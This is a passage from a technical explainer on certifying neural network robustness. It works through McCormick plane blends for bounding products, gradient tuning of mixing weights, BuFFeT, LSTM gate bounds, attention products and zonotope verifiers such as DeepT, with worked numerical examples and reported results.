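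But two passes cover only two of the 2^k possible choices. Suppose the output adds the product from the diagonal example to a copy of it with the signs of both factors flipped. The true minimum is −4, but either pass gives −16, because the plane that gives a tighter bound on one product gives a looser bound on the other. Interval arithmetic gives a tighter bound of −12.

Choosing separately for each product solves this case. The verifier treats each product as if it were the output, carries L1 and L2 to the input, and keeps the plane with the higher minimum, which gives −4 for the sum. The extra computation depends on where the product goes next. If it feeds another nonlinear operation, the verifier needs the product's interval anyway and carries only one extra linear function per side. The terms of a dot product feed a sum, so the verifier would not otherwise bound them individually, and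 a score with 64 terms needs 64 additional pairs of candidates on each side. The separate choice can also give a looser bound on the margin. For xy − 10x + 20, it picks L1, the better plane for xy alone, and returns −10, while L2 would have given −4.

Interval arithmetic is a useful safeguard with either rule. The verifier computes the four corner products and keeps the tighter of the interval bound and the concretized linear bound. The result is sound because both bounds are. This adds only four multiplications per product and no extra backward pass. For large matrix products, where memory can be a concern, auto_LiRPA has an option that computes interval bounds without expanding every elementary multiplication.

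This safeguard matters most when the intervals are centred on zero. Let x and y vary independently over [−1, 1]. Then L1 is −x − y − 1 and L2 is x + y − 1. Both have a minimum of −3, so trying both planes doesn't help. Interval arithmetic gives −1, the exact minimum of xy.

The tighter interval leaves the plane unchanged but also tightens the bounds in later layers. If the product in the diagonal example feeds a ReLU, the chord over the ReLU depends on the product's interval. At an input of zero, the ReLU's output is zero, but the chord's value is about 1.7 for the interval [−2, 12], 4 for [−6, 12] and 6.5 for [−14, 12]. Using interval arithmetic when the linear bound gives −14 removes more than a third of the chord's error at that point.

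The table compares the lower bounds that the rules give in these examples. The row for both planes at once uses max(L1, L2) over the whole input region, as a linear programming solver would.

| Rule | Diagonal example, xy | Same, signs of both factors flipped | Diagonal example, xy − 10x + 20 | x and y independent in [−1, 1] | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always L1 | −2 | −14 | −10 | −3 | One pass |
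| L1 or L2, whichever gives the better final bound | −2 | −2 | −4 | −3 | Two passes |
| Always L1, or intervals if tighter | −2 | −6 | −10 | −1 | One pass and four multiplications per product |
| Both planes at once | −2 | −2 | −1 | −1 | Up to 2^k linear functions, or a solver |
| True minimum | −2 | −2 | 1.25 | −1 | |

Trying both planes and adding the interval safeguard gives −2, −2, −4 and −1. This combination is a sensible default for a verifier that has time for a second pass. If there is time for only one pass, adding the interval safeguard to the fixed pair takes almost no extra computation.

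Liu and colleagues stress that neither plane is always best. They also tested a rule that picks a plane by comparing areas, as is done for a ReLU, but it did worse than the fixed pair on some of their Transformer problems. Even the better of L1 and L2 can give a looser bound than using both. In the third example, the better plane gives −4 and the two together give −1. A single plane can also give −1 if the verifier blends a quarter of L1 with three quarters of L2.

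## How to optimize the mixture of planes

The blend of a quarter of L1 and three quarters of L2 is sound because neither plane exceeds xy on the box. For any mixing weight α from 0 to 1,

αL1 + (1 − α)L2 ≤ α·xy + (1 − α)·xy = xy

and the same argument with the inequality reversed shows that αU1 + (1 − α)U2 never falls below xy. Shi and colleagues added these blends to α,β-CROWN as part of GenBaB, the splitting framework in their 2024 paper. The verifier could already tune its bounds for ReLUs, but not for products. Collecting terms gives the coefficients:

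| Plane | Coefficient of x | Coefficient of y | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| αL1 + (1 − α)L2 | αl_y + (1 − α)u_y | αl_x + (1 − α)u_x | −αl_x l_y − (1 − α)u_x u_y |
| αU1 + (1 − α)U2 | αu_y + (1 − α)l_y | αl_x + (1 − α)u_x | −αl_x u_y − (1 − α)u_x l_y |

The lower and upper planes have separate weights, so a product has two numbers to tune.

It is easy to get the constant wrong by following the form px + qy − pq, blending the coefficients and then subtracting their product. For a lower plane, this makes the constant too large by α(1 − α)w_x w_y, and the plane is no longer sound. On the box [1, 3] by [−2, 4] with α = 1/2, the correct blend is x + 2y − 5. The mistaken method gives x + 2y − 2, which fails the corner test because it equals 7 at (1, 4), where xy is 4.

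A blended lower plane lies below the product by (1 − α)w_x w_y at (l_x, l_y) and by αw_x w_y at (u_x, u_y). Changing α therefore shifts a fixed total error between these two corners, and the best α depends on where the worst input lies.

### When a blend beats both planes

If x and y both equal the input t, which ranges over [−1, 1], then L1 = −2t − 1 and L2 = 2t − 1. L1 is lowest at t = 1 and L2 at t = −1, and each gives a bound of −3. The blend αL1 + (1 − α)L2 equals 2(1 − 2α)t − 1, and its lowest value is −1 − 2|1 − 2α|.

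| α | Blended plane | Lower bound on xy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (L2) | 2t − 1 | −3 |
| 1/4 | t − 1 | −2 |
| 1/2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3/4 | −t − 1 | −2 |
| 1 (L1) | −2t − 1 | −3 |

At α = 1/2 the slopes cancel, leaving the constant −1. The true minimum of t² is 0, but no weight can give a lower bound above −1, because both planes equal −1 at t = 0. Interval arithmetic also gives −1, so the blend does not improve on the interval safeguard here. It does improve on it for xy − 10x + 20 from the diagonal example, where x = 2 + t and y = 1 + 3t. The best blend gives −1 there, while interval arithmetic gives −16.

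The remaining error in the t² example comes from bounding x and y as if they were independent. Results for LiSHT, an activation function defined as x·tanh(x), suggest that this error can be large in practice. In *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) bounded LiSHT as a single function of x. They compared their method with α-CROWN, a form of bound propagation with tuned weights that uses custom bounds for some activations and breaks others into elementary operations. On a network that classifies handwritten digits, α-CROWN proved 0 of 100 cases before tuning and 9 after, while their method proved 81 before and 86 after. They don't say how α-CROWN treated LiSHT, but if it multiplied x by tanh(x), one would expect a gap of this kind.

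### The best blend equals a linear program

Suppose a margin contains k products whose factors are affine functions of the input z, and that the interval bounds are fixed. If all the products have positive coefficients A_i, the blended planes give the bound

g(α, z) = A₁(α₁L1₁ + (1 − α₁)L2₁) + … + A_k(α_kL1_k + (1 − α_k)L2_k) + linear terms

where the planes are now functions of z. A product with a negative coefficient has a blend of its upper planes instead, and the argument is the same.

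For given weights, the certified margin is the minimum of g over the input region. The best weights therefore give

max over α of (min over z of g(α, z))

A linear program that keeps both planes computes something that looks different. At each input it may use the higher plane of every product, so its bound is

min over z of (max over α of g(α, z))

because the maximum over α_i at a fixed input is reached by putting all the weight on the higher plane. The minimax theorem says that these two numbers are equal if g is linear in z for fixed α, linear in α for fixed z, and both sets are convex, closed and bounded. All of this holds here: the weights form a cube, and the usual input regions are boxes or balls. So one plane per product, with the right weights, gives exactly the bound that a solver would get from both planes. In the t² example, the higher plane at each input is 2|t| − 1, whose minimum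 is −1, the same as the best blend.

The theorem also shows that a verifier needs no lower planes other than blends of L1 and L2. A sound lower plane P can't exceed max(L1, L2) anywhere on the box, because that maximum is the convex envelope of the product. Applying the theorem to the difference between the blend and P gives a single α for which the blend is at least P on the whole box. Optimizing one weight per side is therefore enough.

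When several layers contain products, the coefficient A_i of an early product depends on the weights chosen in later layers. The bound then contains products of weights, so the theorem doesn't apply directly, but linear programming duality gives the result. The dual multipliers of the two planes are αA_i and (1 − α)A_i, so searching over α means searching over dual solutions. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by Salman and colleagues that establishes the same correspondence for the slopes of ReLU lower bounds.

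In deeper networks, the correspondence needs the earlier linear bounds to imply each factor's interval. A linear program with all four planes also keeps each factor inside its interval, because U1 − L1 = w_y(x − l_x) can't be negative. If the earlier bounds already imply x ≥ l_x, this constraint adds nothing. But if l_x came from a tighter source, such as the interval safeguard, the solver can use this constraint while the blended planes can't, so the solver's bound may be higher. Splitting has a similar effect. Xu and colleagues note that the two methods are no longer equivalent after a split, even with the best weights.

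### The search, step by step

The best weights usually have no formula, so the verifier searches for them with gradients.

1. Choose a starting weight between 0 and 1 for every plane. α = 1 reproduces the fixed pair L1 and U1, and α = 1/2 treats both planes equally.
2. Run the backward pass with the blended planes and concretize. The result is the certified margin for these weights.
3. If the margin is positive, stop, because the property holds.
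4. Compute the gradient of the margin with respect to every weight. Automatic differentiation does this, since the backward pass consists of ordinary matrix operations.
5. Move each weight a small step in the direction that raises the margin, and clip it to [0, 1].
6. Go back to step 2, and give up after a fixed number of steps.

With fixed intervals and one layer of products, the gradient for a product with a positive coefficient is A_i(L1_i − L2_i), evaluated at the current worst input. A gradient step therefore shifts weight toward whichever plane is higher at that input.

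Consider the margin xy − 10x + 21.5 in the diagonal example. Its true minimum is 2.75, and interval arithmetic gives −14.5. The blended bound is 0.5 + (3 − 12α)t, and the gradient is −12t at the worst t. Starting from L1 with a step size of 0.1 that halves after each step, the search runs as follows:

| Pass | α | Certified margin | Worst t | Next α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −8.5 | 1 | −0.2, clipped to 0 |
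| 2 | 0 | −2.5 | −1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −3.7 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.15 | −0.7 | −1 | 0.225 |
| 6 | 0.225 | 0.2 | −1 | stop |

Neither plane alone proves this property, but the sixth pass does. The margin falls twice before then, because the worst input jumps from one end of the region to the other and the gradient flips sign. A verifier should therefore keep the best margin it has found, which is sound because every pass produces a valid bound. For the same reason, a bug in the gradient code can loosen the bound but can't produce a false proof, as long as the weights stay in [0, 1].

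With a constant step size of 0.1, the search would never settle in this example, because every step moves α by 1.2 and clipping sends it back and forth between 0 and 1. Kern and colleagues had a similar problem with activation functions. Clipping the slopes to their useful range helped a lot, but the result still depended heavily on the learning rate. When they instead wrote each slope as a sigmoid of an unrestricted parameter, which keeps the slope in that range, the bounds improved steadily even at higher learning rates.

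The same trick works for mixing weights, with α = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and a search over θ. The benefit may be smaller for products because their useful range is always [0, 1], while in Kern and colleagues' setting it differs from unit to unit and can be as narrow as 0.057 to 0.125. A sigmoid also never reaches 0 or 1 exactly, so the search can start close to a pure McCormick plane but not exactly at one.

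Tuning takes much longer than a single pass. On a six-layer network with tanh activations, α-CROWN proved 10 of 100 cases in about 19 seconds without tuning and 20 cases in about an hour with 20 gradient steps for each bound. This network contains no products of two varying factors, but tuning the planes for such products is also slow because every step repeats the backward passes.

### Shared weights and separate weights

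A network usually has more than one output to bound, and the best weights differ between them. Suppose the diagonal example has two outputs,

p = xy
q = xy − 10x + 18

The lower bound for p is tightest at α = 1, where it is −2, and the lower bound for q is tightest at α = 1/4, where it is −3. If both outputs share one weight α between 1/4 and 1, the bounds are 12α − 14 for p and −12α for q. Raising α then tightens the bound for p by as much as it loosens the bound for q, so the two always add up to −14, compared with −5 for separate weights. Sharing a weight is still sound, since every α gives valid planes for any output.

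The same applies to intermediate quantities, because the verifier bounds each one as if it were an output. The minimax result holds for one bound at a time, so reaching the linear program's value for every bound requires a separate set of weights for each.

Separate weights for every bound usually take too much memory. Take a sentence of 20 tokens and a Transformer with a hidden size of 512. The attention scores in one layer contain 20 × 20 × 512 = 204,800 elementary products. The next layer has 20 × 512 = 10,240 values that need intervals, each with a lower and an upper bound. Separate weights for all these bounds come to about 4.2 billion numbers, or 17 gigabytes in single precision. The gradients and the two running averages kept by Adam, a common optimizer, each take the same amount, for a total of about 67 gigabytes. If all the bounds share one weight for each product's lower plane and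 one for its upper plane, the weights take 1.6 megabytes. A reasonable compromise is to keep separate weights for the few final margins and share weights among the intermediate bounds.

### Weights that also move the intervals

So far the intervals have stayed fixed while the weights changed. In a deep network, the weights in early layers also affect the intervals of later factors, which determine the later planes. Xu and colleagues found that a tuned bound can therefore be tighter than the linear program's. The linear program needs all its intervals fixed in advance, because treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear, whereas gradient-based tuning can improve the output bound by tightening the intervals of earlier layers. In an example they plotted for a ReLU network, the tuned bound started far below the linear program's and soon rose above it. A new linear program built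 with the tuned intervals was only slightly tighter than the tuned bound.

With fixed intervals and one layer of products, the certified margin is a minimum of linear functions of the weights. It is therefore concave, so every local maximum is also global. This no longer holds when the intervals also change, and the search may stop at a poor local optimum. Xu and colleagues point out that gradient steps can't guarantee the best weights.

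The outputs p and q show how a search can get stuck. Feed each one into a ReLU, and measure the error of each ReLU's chord by its height at an input of zero. The upper bounds are 12 for p and 6 for q at every α, so the shared weight changes only the lower bounds. Scoring each weight by the total height of the two chords at zero, and leaving out the interval safeguard, gives:

| α | Lower bound on p | Lower bound on q | Total error of the chords at zero |
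|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −14 | −6 | 9.46 |
| 1/4 | −11 | −3 | 7.74 |
| about 0.39 | −9.3 | −4.7 | 7.88 |
| 1 | −2 | −12 | 5.71 |

A search that starts from L2, at α = 0, moves to 1/4 and stops, because small steps in either direction increase the error. The best weight is at the other end of the range, past a hump in the error, and a search that starts from α = 1/2 or from L1 finds it. Separate weights would reduce the total to 3.71 and remove the hump. Running the search from both L1 and L2 takes twice as much computation, but it is a simple way to protect against a bad start.

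### BuFFeT, a test on Transformers

Liu and colleagues tested both a cheap rule and a gradient search on Transformers in their 2026 paper, with a method called BuFFeT. They arrive at the blends by writing the better of two planes as a ReLU:

max(L1, L2) = L1 + ReLU(L2 − L1)
min(U1, U2) = U1 − ReLU(U1 − U2)

The ReLU adds L2 − L1 when L2 is higher than L1 and zero otherwise. Replacing each ReLU with a lower bound keeps the bounds sound, and any line through the origin with slope s from 0 to 1 is a lower bound. This gives (1 − s)L1 + sL2 for the lower plane and (1 − s)U1 + sU2 for the upper one. These are the planes in GenBaB with s = 1 − α, so the ReLU form adds no new bounds, but it lets verifiers apply methods for choosing the slope of a ReLU's lower line to products.

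Huang and colleagues also proposed adjustable linear bounds for the inner products in attention, in two parametrized families.

BuFFeT comes in two versions. The rule-based version chooses s by the area criterion for ReLUs. For a ReLU input in [l, u], it sets s = 0 when |l| > |u| and s = 1 when |u| > |l|. The optimizing version tunes all the slopes with Adam. It minimizes log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the certified margin, and stops as soon as m is positive. This loss falls as the margin rises, so minimizing it gives the same optimal weights as maximizing the margin.

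### Why the area rule should tie

The area rule has a problem that Liu and colleagues don't discuss. Let a and b be the positions of x and y in their intervals, from 0 at the lower end to 1 at the upper end. The inputs to the two ReLUs are then

U1 − U2 = w_x w_y (a − b)
L2 − L1 = w_x w_y (a + b − 1)

Over the whole box, both range from −w_x w_y to w_x w_y. The areas are therefore equal whatever the intervals, so the rule gives no preference. Shi and colleagues found the same tie when they minimized the volume.

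Liu and colleagues compute the range of U1 − U2 as above, taking the upper or lower end of each factor's interval separately. Their rule covers |l| > |u| and |u| > |l|, but not the ties this calculation produces. Something must break those ties, because the rule-based version gives different results from the fixed pair. They say only that the rule-based version spends extra time computing the ranges of the ReLU inputs. Either their program computes those ranges in some other way, or rounding errors decide which plane it keeps.

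Carrying the difference L2 − L1 back to the input and concretizing it there takes into account how the factors move together, but this comparison also ties whenever the factors are affine in the input and the input region is symmetric. At the centre of the region, each factor is then at the middle of its interval, so a = b = 1/2 and the difference is zero. Since the difference is affine, it ranges equally far above and below zero. In the diagonal example, L2 − L1 is 12t, which ranges over [−12, 12], although L1 gives a much tighter bound than L2.

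So the attention scores in the first layer would still tie. Only later products, whose factors have passed through a nonlinear operation, could have lopsided ranges. This would fit the one-layer results, where the rule and the fixed pair performed about the same, but those results are weak evidence because the optimizing version gained little there either. An implementation of the rule should log how often |l| and |u| are equal and define what to do when they are.

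### What the tests found

Liu and colleagues used 10 sentiment classifiers, five trained on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and five on Yelp reviews. Each set of five consisted of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model, and four Transformers with one, two, three and six layers, each with 8 attention heads and a hidden size of 512. The models classified about 81% to 83% of the SST test sentences and 91% of the Yelp reviews correctly.

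Each model had 140 tasks, for a total of 1,400. In each task, the embedding of one word (the vector that represents it) may change by up to ε, measured by the sum of the absolute changes. To find the largest ε they could certify, the researchers doubled ε from 0.01 until the proof failed, then repeatedly halved the remaining range. The baseline was Shi and colleagues' fixed pair from 2020.

On one-layer models, all three methods certified similar radii, and the gains grew with depth. At six layers, the area rule certified radii up to 1.8 times the baseline's, and the optimizing version up to 3.6 times. On TinyBERT, the gain reached about 2.7 times. Liu and colleagues attribute the trend to the larger number of products in deeper models, each of which can benefit from a better plane. Typical gains are smaller than these best cases. In their box plots, the optimizing version's median was consistently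 above the area rule's.

The rule did worse than the fixed pair on some tasks, including some with the six-layer Yelp model and both TinyBERT models. Liu and colleagues consider such losses normal for a heuristic based on area. The optimizing version did worse than the baseline on only one of 1,400 tasks, which used the three-layer Yelp model.

The search could have avoided that one failure by starting from s = 0. Its first pass would then reproduce the baseline exactly, so if it kept the best margin it couldn't do worse at any radius. Liu and colleagues describe a search that starts from random slopes, and they list starts like s = 0 as future work. In one problem they plotted, the search took about 100 steps to prove a property that the baseline had proved in one pass, and about 600 steps to exceed the baseline's margin. In another, the baseline failed and the search found a proof after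 about 800 steps.

The table gives the average time in seconds to find the largest certifiable radius for one task, on two A6000 graphics processors.

| Model | Fixed pair | Area rule | Optimized slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, one layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.77 |
| SST, six layers | 11.38 | 12.57 | 973.50 |
| SST, TinyBERT | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281.07 |
| Yelp, one layer | 0.08 | 0.13 | 2.68 |
| Yelp, six layers | 8.05 | 9.43 | 673.42 |
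| Yelp, TinyBERT | 2.29 | 3.34 | 175.38 |

The rule took 1.1 to 1.7 times as long as the baseline, and optimization took 33.5 to 96.9 times as long. The ratio for optimization didn't grow with depth, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a fairly stable number of steps, each taking about as long as one baseline pass. Even so, a task on the six-layer SST model took about 16 minutes on average.

The comparison leaves out α,β-CROWN, which can already tune the same mixtures through GenBaB. The experiments show that tuned planes outperform a fixed pair on these models, but not that BuFFeT outperforms other verifiers that tune them. Both datasets have only two classes, so each task has a single margin, and the experiments do not test sharing weights between several margins.

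On the three-layer SST model, Liu and colleagues compared certified margins at a fixed radius. They started from s = 0 and ran Adam for 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.05. Tuning the product planes raised the average margin by 0.46%, less than the 1.18% from a tighter bound for softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights. Both together raised it by 1.61%. These gains are smaller than those at six layers, but they don't contradict them, because the six-layer experiments measured the largest certifiable radius instead of the margin at one radius.

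## How to bound the products in LSTM gates and in attention

Before Transformers, verifiers met products of two varying quantities in recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries information from each step to the next. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, carries two vectors, a hidden state h and a cell state c. For each new input x it computes

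f = σ(W_f x + V_f h + b_f)
i = σ(W_i x + V_i h + b_i)
o = σ(W_o x + V_o h + b_o)
g = tanh(W_g x + V_g h + b_g)
c′ = f·c + i·g
h′ = o·tanh(c′)

W, V and b are trained weights, and the dots mean entry-by-entry multiplication of vectors. The sigmoid σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)) maps any number to a number between 0 and 1. The forget gate f scales the old cell state, the input gate i scales the new candidate g, and the output gate o scales what the network passes on.

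Each step therefore contains three products per unit: f·c, i·g and o·tanh(c′). An LSTM with 128 units that reads 32 words has 12,288 of them. Shi and colleagues (2024) point out that the cell state feeds both a tanh and the next step's product with the forget gate, so its interval bounds affect both nonlinear operations.

### One LSTM step with numbers

Take a single unit and let one number t in [−1, 1] drive everything:

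f = σ(1 + t)
i = σ(1 − t)
g = tanh(1 + t)
c = 1.5 + 0.5t

The intervals are [0.5, 0.881] for both gates, [0, 0.964] for g and [1, 2] for c. The simplest route bounds each activation with lines and then bounds the products with McCormick planes. For inputs above zero, σ and tanh curve downward, so a chord bounds each from below and a tangent from above:

0.690 + 0.190t ≤ f ≤ 0.731 + 0.197t
0.690 − 0.190t ≤ i ≤ 0.731 − 0.197t
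0.482 + 0.482t ≤ g ≤ 0.762 + 0.420t

The fixed pair L1 and U1 gives

f + 0.5c − 0.5 ≤ f·c ≤ 2f + 0.5c − 1
0.5g ≤ i·g ≤ 0.964i + 0.5g − 0.482

Every coefficient is nonnegative, so the lower planes take the lower lines and the upper planes take the upper lines. Adding the two products gives

1.181 + 0.681t ≤ c′ ≤ 1.816 + 0.664t

which concretizes to [0.5, 2.48]. Interval arithmetic gives [0.5, 2.61], and the exact range is [0.5, 2.24]. The verifier then bounds tanh(c′) on the new interval, multiplies by o in the same way, and moves to the next step.

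### One plane for the whole surface

A verifier can also skip the intermediate quantities and bound σ(p)·tanh(q) directly as a surface over p and q, the inputs of the gate and the candidate. In the example, p = 1 − t and q = 1 + t, and both lie in [0, 2]. The separate route amounts to the plane

σ(p)·tanh(q) ≤ 0.204 + 0.190p + 0.210q

This plane never touches the surface, because U1 is exact only where the gate is at its lower end or the candidate is at its upper end, while the tangents are exact only at p = 1 and q = 1. The smallest gap between the plane and the surface is about 0.031, near p = 0.6 and q = 1.15. Lowering the plane by that amount keeps it sound and reduces the upper bound on c′ from 2.48 to 2.45. A search that also tilts the plane could reduce the bound further.

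The joint route does not give a tighter lower bound here. The surface is concave in p for fixed q and in q for fixed p, so a plane is a sound lower bound exactly when it lies on or below the surface at all four corners. The planes from the separate route each touch the surface at three corners, and no sound plane leaves less volume below the surface.

The four-corner test fails in general once an activation's input can be negative, because sigmoid and tanh curve upward there. For a gate times a cell state, σ(p)·c, the check is still easy: the surface is a straight line in c, so it is enough to compare the plane with two curves in p, one at each end of c's interval. For σ(p)·tanh(q) both directions bend. The plane Ap + Bq + C is closest to the surface either on the edge of the box or at a point where the slopes agree:

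σ′(p)·tanh(q) = A
σ(p)·tanh′(q) = B

Three verifiers for recurrent networks bound the joint surface, but they find the planes differently. POPQORN (Ko et al., 2019) searches for each plane by gradient descent. It extended certified radii from feed-forward networks to plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and gated recurrent units. Because it can certify a separate radius for each time step, it also shows which parts of a sequence a prediction is most sensitive to.

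In *Cert-RNN*, Du, Ji and colleagues (2021) replaced the search with formulas. They divided the possible intervals into cases according to how the surface bends and derived bounding planes for each. They reported larger certified radii and shorter running times than POPQORN.

*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen et al., 2021) presents PROVER, which samples points on the surface and solves a small linear program for the plane that fits them most closely from one side. The plane may cross the surface between samples, so PROVER finds the exact largest violation by checking the edges and the points where the slopes agree, then shifts the plane by that amount. It keeps several candidate planes for each surface and tunes their mixture by gradient descent on the property to prove, much as α blends L1 and L2. Its main result was verifying speech classifiers,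 including the nonlinear processing that turns sound into network inputs.

A joint plane can help only where an activation feeds directly into a product. It also needs code written for one specific combination of functions, while separate bounds for σ, tanh and multiplication work for any network that contains them. In the example, the better offset removes 0.03 of a total error of 0.24.

### The two products in attention

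Attention has no gates, but it multiplies varying quantities twice. Each token, a word or piece of a word, has a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v, all affine functions of the token's current representation. For the token at position i, one attention head computes

s_ij = (q_i1 k_j1 + … + q_id k_jd)/√d
a_ij = e^(s_ij)/(e^(s_i1) + … + e^(s_in))
z_i = a_i1 v_1 + … + a_in v_n

Attention multiplies queries by keys to get scores, applies softmax to turn the scores into attention weights, and multiplies the weights by values. With 32 tokens and vectors of length 64, one head computes 65,536 products in each of the two multiplications. Shi et al. (2020) split softmax into exponentials, a sum and a quotient.

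Planes for a dot product are sums of planes for its terms. Writing the interval bounds of q_im as [l_q, u_q] and those of k_jm as [l_k, u_k], with separate values for every m, the lower plane is

√d·s_ij ≥ Σ (l_k q_im + l_q k_jm − l_q l_k)

The errors also add up, and each term contributes at most w_q w_k.

The weight and the value in the last line depend on the same tokens, but the planes do not reflect this dependence. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, one with score 0 and value 0, and the other with score t and value 2 − t, where t is in [−1, 1]. The second token's weight is σ(t), so the output is σ(t)(2 − t), which has a maximum of 1 at t = 0.

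| Method | Upper bound on the output |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2.19 |
| U1 | 1.68 |
| U2 | 1.73 |
| Best blend of U1 and U2 | 1.24 |
| Exact maximum | 1 |

Interval arithmetic multiplies the largest weight, 0.731 at t = 1, by the largest value, 3 at t = −1. The linear bounds in the table use the line 0.505 + 0.236t as an upper bound on σ(t). The best blend is 53% U1, which makes its slope in t zero.

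### Why Shi and colleagues propagate forward through attention

Backward propagation becomes expensive in attention because every position's output depends on every position's input. For a sentence of n tokens, the verifier must store coefficients for n² pairs of positions, and it must do so for each pair of layers. Shi and colleagues avoid this with a forward process inside each attention layer:

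1. Bound every query, key and value coordinate above and below by linear functions of the word embeddings that may change.
2. Build the planes for each score. Replace each query and key coordinate by its lower or upper linear bound, depending on the sign of its coefficient as in a backward pass, then add up the terms.
3. Carry the results through softmax in the same way.
4. Treat the weighted sum of values as another dot product and repeat step 2.
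5. Store the final linear bounds. A later backward pass runs only to the nearest attention layer, where it substitutes these stored bounds and jumps straight to the input.

The forward process only needs coefficients for the words that may change, which are usually few. For a network with m operations and a sentence of length n, the number of coefficient matrices falls from the order of m²n² to m²n, so the reduction grows with sentence length.

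The price is that forward propagation bounds quantities too early. Suppose r lies in [0, 1] and the network computes

y₁ = r + t
y₂ = r − t

and then outputs y₁ − y₂. A backward pass starts from the output, where the two copies of r cancel, and finds 2t exactly. A forward pass first bounds y₁ from below by t and y₂ from above by 1 − t, which gives 2t − 1. The cancellation is no longer available because the forward pass has already replaced r by two different worst cases. Shi and colleagues show that, in a feed-forward network, the gap between the upper and lower coefficients grows with the absolute values of the weights in a forward pass, whereas a backward pass keeps the signs and lets terms cancel.

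They tested the compromise on Transformers with hidden sizes cut by 75%, because the fully backward version was too slow on larger ones. The table gives the average certified radius, measured as the Euclidean length of the change to one word's embedding, and the computation time in seconds.

| Method | Yelp radius | Yelp time | SST radius | SST time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward everywhere | 0.599 | 12.4 | 0.366 | 12.6 |
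| Backward everywhere | 0.947 | 140.4 | 0.439 | 178.8 |
| Forward in attention, backward elsewhere | 0.946 | 26.0 | 0.439 | 24.3 |

The combination loses almost nothing against the fully backward pass and takes between a seventh and a fifth of the time.

### Certified radii on Transformers

In the main experiments, Shi and colleagues used Transformers with one to three layers, four attention heads and a hidden size of 256. They averaged results over 10 correctly classified test sentences per model and let one word's embedding change at a time. For comparison, they searched the vocabulary for the closest word that changes the prediction. The distance to that word is an upper limit on the true safe radius, which may be smaller because embeddings that match no word can also change the prediction.

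| Model | Interval arithmetic | Linear bounds | Closest word that changes the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, one layer | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp, two layers | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp, three layers | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST, one layer | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST, two layers | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST, three layers | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 |

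At one layer, the linear bounds certify radii more than a thousand times larger than interval arithmetic. At three layers the ratio is over a hundred million, mainly because interval arithmetic certifies only tiny radii. The radii from the linear bounds also shrink with depth, to about 7% of the upper limit on the three-layer Yelp model and 29% on the three-layer SST model. If two words may change at once, the average certified radius on the three-layer models falls to 0.035 for Yelp and 0.083 for SST.

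These models differ slightly from standard Transformers in their layer normalization, which normally subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Both the numerator and the denominator vary with the input. Shi and colleagues removed the division. With it, the average radius on the one-layer Yelp model was 0.019 instead of 0.483, although accuracy was almost the same (91.7% with the division and 91.5% without). The division requires a lower bound on the squared deviations, and that bound is zero whenever a deviation can take either sign.

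Certified radii also help find the words that matter most to a prediction, because a small radius means that a small change to the word might alter the prediction. On 100 SST sentences, Shi and colleagues scored words by how far human raters placed them from neutral. The words with the smallest certified radii averaged 0.57, compared with 0.47 for the words that the model's gradient ranked most important. The words with the largest radii averaged 0.01, compared with 0.40 for the words that the gradient ranked least important.

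### Multiplying zonotopes

Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, replaced the pairs of linear bounds with zonotopes in their verifier, DeepT. A zonotope writes every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared noise symbols, each of which ranges over [−1, 1]:

x = x₀ + x₁e₁ + … + x_r e_r
y = y₀ + y₁e₁ + … + y_r e_r

Affine layers act on the coefficients exactly, and two quantities that contain the same symbol move together. Multiplying x by y gives a constant, a linear part and a quadratic part:

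xy = x₀y₀ + Σ (x₀y_i + y₀x_i) e_i + Σ x_i y_j e_i e_j

The constant and linear parts of the product are already affine in the noise symbols. The verifier encloses the quadratic part in an interval and represents that interval as its midpoint plus a new noise symbol scaled by half the interval's width.

If x and y vary independently, each with its own symbol, this gives exactly the McCormick blend with α = 1/2. On the box [1, 3] by [−2, 4], x = 2 + e₁ and y = 1 + 3e₂, so the quadratic part is 3e₁e₂, which lies in [−3, 3]. The lower bound is

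xy ≥ x₀y + y₀x − x₀y₀ − 3 = x + 2y − 5

which is the half-and-half blend of L1 and L2. The zonotope therefore starts from a balanced plane without a search, but it cannot tilt the plane toward the property the way α does.

Accounting for symbols shared by x and y can tighten the bound. In the diagonal example, x = 2 + t and y = 1 + 3t, so xy = 2 + 7t + 3t². A fast enclosure that ignores the repeated symbol puts 3t² in [−3, 3] and gives a lower bound of −8. Using t² ≥ 0 narrows that range to [0, 3] and raises the bound to −5. The true minimum is −2, which L1 alone gives.

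In a dot product, adding the coefficients of each e_i e_j over all the terms before taking absolute values can also tighten the enclosure, because coefficients with opposite signs cancel. This takes more computation because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of symbols. DeepT offers both a fast and a more precise enclosure.

DeepT introduces the multi-norm zonotope, which groups some of the symbols and limits their joint length instead of limiting each one separately. This gives tighter bounds when the allowed input changes form a ball. If two coordinates may change by a total Euclidean length of 1, their sum can change by at most about 1.41, but a box around the ball allows a change of 2. Huang and colleagues report that DeepT is much more efficient than Shi and colleagues' backward bounds but doesn't certify more.

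*GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tightens the linear bounds on softmax rather than on the products. Huang and colleagues describe this as orthogonal to finding better planes for the products, so a verifier could use both.

### Tunable planes for attention

Like BuFFeT, the method of Huang and colleagues tunes the planes during verification. They compare two families of planes. One consists of blends of L1 with L2 and of U1 with U2. The other consists of tangent planes to a curved lower bound on xy.

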